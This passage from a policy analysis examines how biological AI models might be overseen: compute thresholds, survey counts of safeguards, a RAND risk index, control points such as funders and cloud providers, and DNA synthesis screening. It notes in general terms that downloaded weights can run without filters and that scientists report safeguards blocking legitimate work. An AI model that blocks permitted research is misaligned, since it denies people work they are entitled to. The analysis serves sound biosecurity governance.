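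A model that passes these thresholds must also be general enough for the law to cover it. A DNA model trained with 1e26 FLOP would have to be general-purpose under the EU's definition and sufficiently general under California's.

The old biological threshold would have become outdated much faster. The largest biological model had already used six times the threshold of 1e23 FLOP when Biden signed the order, and Evo 2 used 22 times the threshold sixteen months later. Many other models were not far behind. A developer whose largest model used 1e22 FLOP would cross the threshold in 2.8 years if its training compute grew 2.3-fold a year, or in 1.8 years if it grew 3.7-fold a year.

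Falling prices have a similar effect. Either of the two NIH equipment awards described earlier would now pay for a 1e23 FLOP run, so a threshold that first applied to a few well-funded developers would also cover ordinary university labs with a single grant of that size. Some of those labs would be training models that are no longer near the frontier and have little to do with dangerous biology.

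Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let capable models fall below the threshold. At the illustrative rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, so a model that needed 1e23 FLOP in October 2023 would need about 2.8e22 by December 2026. Raising the threshold to exempt ordinary labs would leave out more of these models, and lowering it to include them would also bring in many more harmless ones.

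Lawmakers expected their thresholds to need revision. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to update its figures regularly, and the EU's Commission must adjust the 1e25 threshold when technology changes. In California, a state agency will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. None of these arrangements requires anyone to track biological models separately. To set a sensible threshold for those models, a regulator would have to start from databases that have no compute estimate for most models.

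## What surveys of risk and safeguards say about where oversight must reach

Current rules mainly cover large AI companies, which are also the developers most likely to test their models for biological risks and restrict their use. Developers of dedicated biological models rarely report doing either. In the main survey of risk, nearly a quarter of the 57 leading tools were rated as needing action. Most of these were open source, and probably at least half used too little compute to reach the old US threshold. Overseeing only AI companies would miss many of the tools that most concern experts. Several proposals instead target research funding, data or DNA orders.

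### Who already takes precautions

For its February 2026 census, Epoch AI looked for three kinds of precaution. A safeguard is a measure to reduce misuse, such as filtering a model's outputs. A risk assessment is a formal process before release, such as consulting biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous.

Of the 1,196 models, 3.2% had a documented safeguard, 2.5% a risk assessment and 2.3% an evaluation. Epoch AI gives only percentages, but they fit the following counts:

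| Precaution | Frontier language models (22) | All other models (1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| Risk assessment before release | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Risk-related evaluation before release | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |

Evo 2 is one of the few biological models whose developers reported assessing the risks. Even well-known biological models usually lack safeguards. About 25 of the 72 notable models have a safeguard. If the 72 include all 22 language models, 21 of which have safeguards, then about 4 of the other 50 do.

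The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The share is nearly the same in both surveys, but they cover different models and so can't establish a trend.

Many models have no safeguard because they hardly need one. A model that predicts whether a protein dissolves in water poses little danger, and Halstead thinks most biological tools pose limited risks. The census doesn't show how many of the models without safeguards are dangerous.

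The survey may also miss some precautions. Epoch AI checked by hand every safeguard its language model found, which removes false reports, but it did not check every biological model for safeguards the language model had missed. Developers may also take precautions without writing about them. The true shares are probably somewhat higher as a result.

### Why a safeguard may not work

AI companies and developers of biological models use different safeguards. Of the 21 language models with safeguards, about 20 filter requests or outputs during use, and 13 restrict access. Of the 17 other models, 11 were trained further to make them safer, six had dangerous sequences left out of their training data, and only one filters requests or outputs during use.

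Filters and access limits work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. Leaving data out of training is also weak protection for an open model, because users can train it on the missing data. Epoch AI therefore warns against treating a safeguard as evidence that nobody can use a model for harm, and it did not assess whether any of the safeguards worked.

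The 95% figure for language models is also weak evidence of how strong their safeguards are. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* lists a June 2026 report from the same institute that found no agreed way to evaluate AI companies' safeguards against biological misuse.

The share of models with open weights, 23%, is an incomplete measure of openness, because developers share the training data for 46% of models and the training code for 28%. If both are public, anyone can retrain a small model even if its weights are private. A training run of 1e20 FLOP takes about 70 hours on one H100 chip and costs roughly $190 at October 2026 prices. Keeping weights private offers much more protection for a model like Evo 2, which would cost millions of dollars to reproduce, but Arc Institute has published Evo 2's weights.

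### The Global Risk Index

The census counts precautions but doesn't rate how dangerous each model is. In 2025, the research organization RAND Europe and the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools, which attempts to rate that danger.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) rates 57 tools from an initial pool of 1,131 across eight categories. A literature search found 890 of the tools in the pool, experts suggested 196, and a targeted search added 45. The team shortlisted 367 that might be among the most capable, then selected the 57, aiming for variety in what the tools did and how they worked.

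RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability, then combined the scores. It rated 13 tools "Red", the band of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This is partly a result of the scoring, since availability raises a tool's score and an open tool can reach the Red band with less dangerous capabilities than a closed one. With only 13 Red tools, reclassifying one would move the percentage by about eight points.

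The Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capability and its accessibility. If developers had generally held back the more dangerous tools, the correlation should have been negative. But in a sample of 57, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 would not be statistically significant, so developers may have been slightly more careful with dangerous tools without the Index detecting it.

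The 23% share of Red tools doesn't apply to biological AI in general, because the team deliberately chose advanced tools. It did not rate the other 310 tools on the shortlist. If none of them deserved a Red rating, the share for the whole shortlist would be 3.5%. If Red tools were as common among them as among the 57 rated tools, the shortlist would contain about 84 Red tools.

The results will also soon be out of date, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory that will rate new tools as they appear, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for governments. Developers will also be able to estimate a model's risk by entering its characteristics into a calculator. This could help a university group with no biosecurity expert, but using it will be voluntary, and RAND says the result won't serve as a safety certificate.

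### Whether the riskiest tools are the largest

A compute threshold is useful for finding dangerous tools only if those tools tend to use a lot of compute. Outsiders can't check this directly by comparing the ratings in the Index with training compute, because its creators have not named the tools they rated, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. A public list, however, could direct people to the most dangerous tools.

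By early 2025, only about six published models with substantial biological training data were known to have used around 1e23 FLOP or more: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3, the largest ESMC, two versions of Evo 2, and Galactica-120B. Even if all six were Red, the other seven Red tools would have used less, so the 1e23 threshold in the 2023 executive order would have missed more than half of them. This rough estimate could be wrong if some Red tools are large models with no published compute figure, but few developers outside industry could have afforded to train a model that large.

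Other evidence suggests that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Zakaria says developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and open data. Epoch AI suspects compute matters even less for abilities related to misuse than for biological AI in general. In scaling experiments, medium-sized models matched or outperformed much larger ones on some tasks.

However, the Index may understate the risk from large models because it had no separate category for general-purpose biological models, a category that Epoch AI added for its census. A large model could be worrying because it can do many biological tasks, even if small specialized tools do each task better. Regulators might be able to use training compute to help find such models.

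In *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood Randall proposes rules for AI models and automated laboratories that exceed "defined compute and biological capability thresholds". If a model had to exceed both thresholds, the rules would miss small, dangerous tools. If exceeding either were enough, the rules would cover those tools, but also large models with no dangerous abilities. Either way, someone would have to measure biological capability, which is much harder than adding up FLOP.

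A government could test the compute threshold directly if it had the names of the Index's 57 tools. It would need to estimate each tool's compute and count how many Red tools and how many harmless ones were above the threshold.

### Many developers or a few companies

Halstead argued in 2024 that policies designed for chatbots are poorly suited to biological tools. Self-regulation can work when a few similar companies agree on rules, but biological tools have many different developers, who would all have to follow the same norms. Strict national rules could also lead some developers to move abroad. He concluded that governments will probably have to legally require any safeguards they consider necessary.

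The Index supports his view that the developers are dispersed. Its 1,131 tools came from 76 countries, and even the 57 advanced ones came from 24. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also thinks narrow biological tools will probably need different measures from general-purpose models.

One reply is that there will be fewer leading developers if the work shifts toward industry, as NTI thinks possible. Governments could then deal with only a few, as the White House did with the six companies that signed its September accord.

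But companies also keep more of their models private. NTI notes that closed models such as Isomorphic's may be harder to misuse but also harder for outsiders to examine, which could complicate decisions about governance. A regulator might know which company built a model but have little idea what it can do. Existing open tools would also remain available, even if only a few companies built the next generation.

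In 2024, Halstead thought that novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they lacked the necessary biology and programming skills. He expected general-purpose AI to lower those barriers eventually. Claude has since designed proteins by operating several specialized models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, considers the risks of combining general-purpose AI with biological tools. Zakaria warns that such combinations could make misuse easier.

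This gives an AI company some control over how people use tools that other organizations built. If a user asks Claude to run an open protein model, Anthropic can monitor or refuse the request, even though it doesn't control the protein model. Halstead's argument is therefore weaker when users need an AI model's help to run these tools. But an AI company has no such control over experts who can run the tools themselves, or over people who use an open-weight general model. Scientists also told NTI that model safeguards often block legitimate work.

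Halstead also doubts that red-teaming suits biological tools. Chatbot testers can check whether the model reveals dangerous information that experts already have, but testing a design tool could produce new dangerous information, and verifying it might require a hazardous experiment. He suggests that governments regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities and keep the results confidential. The Index offers a similar review of a whole field, though its creators published the overall figures.

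A literature review can't assess a model that a company has never described. As more leading models become private, governments would have to rely on companies' own tests or send in evaluators. Sherwood Randall recommends mandatory biosecurity evaluations before deployment, which would provide that information but could involve the danger Halstead describes. Experts interviewed by NTI say evaluations have limited use until governments decide how much risk they will accept.

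### Where oversight can act

Each point of control reaches a different group, and a shift toward industry would strengthen some and weaken others.

| Point of control | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Effect of a shift toward industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The few developers of leading general-purpose models, and people who use biological tools through them | Universities and nonprofits that release their own tools | Covers more of the frontier if AI companies build the leading models |
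| Biotech and drug companies | Developers of private biological models | Companies that don't disclose their models, and universities | Becomes more important, but the models are hard to see |
| Research funders and journals | Most university groups and many nonprofits | Work with private funding, and models released before publication | Covers less of the frontier but still most published models |
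| Cloud providers | Developers who rent large clusters | Small models, and developers with their own chips | Covers start-ups but misses the largest companies |
| Holders of sensitive data | Any developer who needs restricted data, whatever the model's size | Developers who use public data or their own measurements | Covers less if companies rely on private data |
| DNA synthesis firms | Anyone who orders DNA, whichever model they used | Customers of firms that don't screen | No change if screening is universal, but rules tied to federal grants cover less |

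Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND study from August proposed nine measures aimed at a range of actors, including protection for biological tools and datasets.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes AI companies' safeguards as mostly voluntary and proposes that government-licensed auditors enforce them. Such auditing is practical for a few large companies but would be much harder for hundreds of biotech firms, many of which have never announced a model.

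Incentives might reach more of those firms. Sherwood Randall suggests tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from liability for organizations that pass independent audits. GovAI wants insurers and investors to check biosafety standards before they do business with a company. Investors can ask about unreleased models that no public database lists, although they mainly want to protect their money.

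Companies could also control who uses their models, even if they sell access widely. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* recommends managed access, in which a developer matches access to the level of risk and verifies that users are legitimate. GovAI would require laboratories to prove good biosafety practice before using the riskiest models. A university could also control access to a model on its own servers, but it would have to give up open release.

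Theft becomes a larger concern as models become private. In September 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill directing CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to strengthen protection for biotech companies and sensitive genomic data (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber*). Sherwood Randall would go further and designate biotechnology as critical infrastructure. Better security would not limit access to models that are already open.

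Research funders have strong influence over universities, which build most published models. Sherwood Randall recommends making biosafety and biosecurity compliance a condition of US federal research funding. Funders could similarly require grant recipients to assess a model's risks before releasing it.

Federal conditions would not necessarily apply to projects supported by private foundations, such as work at the Institute for Protein Design under the Huang foundation's computing grant. Most foreign groups would also fall outside them. However, 29% of the models with known developers in Epoch AI's census involved organizations from more than one country. If one of those organizations was American, conditions on it might affect the whole project.

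Journals can influence researchers in any country, but usually only after their models have been released. *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper more than a year after the preprint, when the models were already in wide use. A journal could refuse to publish papers on models released without a risk assessment. This would give developers a reason to assess risks before release, but it would not affect drug companies that never publish.

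A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and for how long, but a job that trains on proteins can look much like one that trains on text. A 1e23 FLOP run takes about 70,000 H100-hours, which would stand out at many providers. A 1e22 FLOP run takes 7,000 H100-hours and costs about $19,000. A rule that flagged every customer who rented that much would catch a lot of ordinary work.

A rule for cloud providers would work best for start-ups and nonprofits that rent large numbers of chips. It would work less well for large AI companies and Biohub, which can train on their own clusters, and for the many small biological models that need far less compute.

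Controls on holders of sensitive data don't depend on a model's size, so they could reach small dangerous tools that a compute threshold would miss. Sherwood Randall proposes a federal office for biological data, tighter limits on access to the most sensitive datasets, and a requirement that AI developers disclose more about their biological training data. With that disclosure, regulators would also know which general-purpose models had been trained on large numbers of sequences, which outsiders now have to infer from tests.

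The restrictions could be fairly narrow and let most protein designers work much as before. Of the 1,009 models with known training data in Epoch AI's census, 159 used the Protein Data Bank but only 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many of those 38 are probably useful for public health, so controls should still give legitimate researchers access.

New controls can't recall data that people have already copied, and nearly half of developers in the census share their training sets. The controls are therefore better suited to new measurements. If a drug company produces those measurements itself, it is both the data holder and the developer, and a federal office that controls access to public datasets would have no control over it.

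Congress is also considering a Senate bill to make data easier to use. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) reports that the Energy Department would create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data, especially data from federal programs. Senator Todd Young says it would preserve privacy and protect the data from exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party. A single entry point could make it easier to check users, but it would also put more valuable data within reach of anyone who passed the checks.

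### DNA synthesis screening

To make a biological agent from a computer design, someone usually needs physical DNA, which laboratories can order from specialist firms or make on a benchtop machine. Synthesis screening means checking both the order and the customer. It doesn't require a regulator to know who built the AI model or whether the customer used one, which is one reason Halstead recommends making it mandatory.

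On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems.

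The penalties give universities good reason to comply. A violation can end a recipient's funding at once and bar it from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't cover laboratories and companies that use only private money, so it will cover a smaller share of the people who order DNA as research moves into industry.

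A Senate bill would close that gap by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers, whoever funded the research. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), on 4 February 2026. Neither it nor a related House bill, H.R.10197, has become law. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation, because bills lapse at the end of each Congress.

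Large US synthesis companies support screening legislation that covers the whole market, because firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. She argues that access to the American market could also persuade foreign suppliers to screen.

Screening has weaknesses that a wider law would not remove. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the November policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer replacements or buybacks. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get enough money to do the work.

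Analysts cited by NTI also question whether S.3741 relies too much on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, since AI tools can design new ones that are not on any list. Sherwood Randall recommends judging sequences by what they do. That should work better for new designs, but it requires predicting function reliably, so screening firms may come to depend on advanced biological models.

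In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. They write for Sentinel Bio, the funder that commissioned Epoch AI's census. A determined buyer could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so they also want policies that make it hard to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. They would test suppliers with realistic trial orders, and want 90% of those suppliers to identify the dangerous sequences.

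Gronvall calls screening only one of many tools and wants more investment in vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sherwood Randall argues that faster detection and response would make an attack less attractive. These measures would also help against a natural outbreak, and they don't depend on finding a model's developer, whether that is a company, a university or a small, unknown group.
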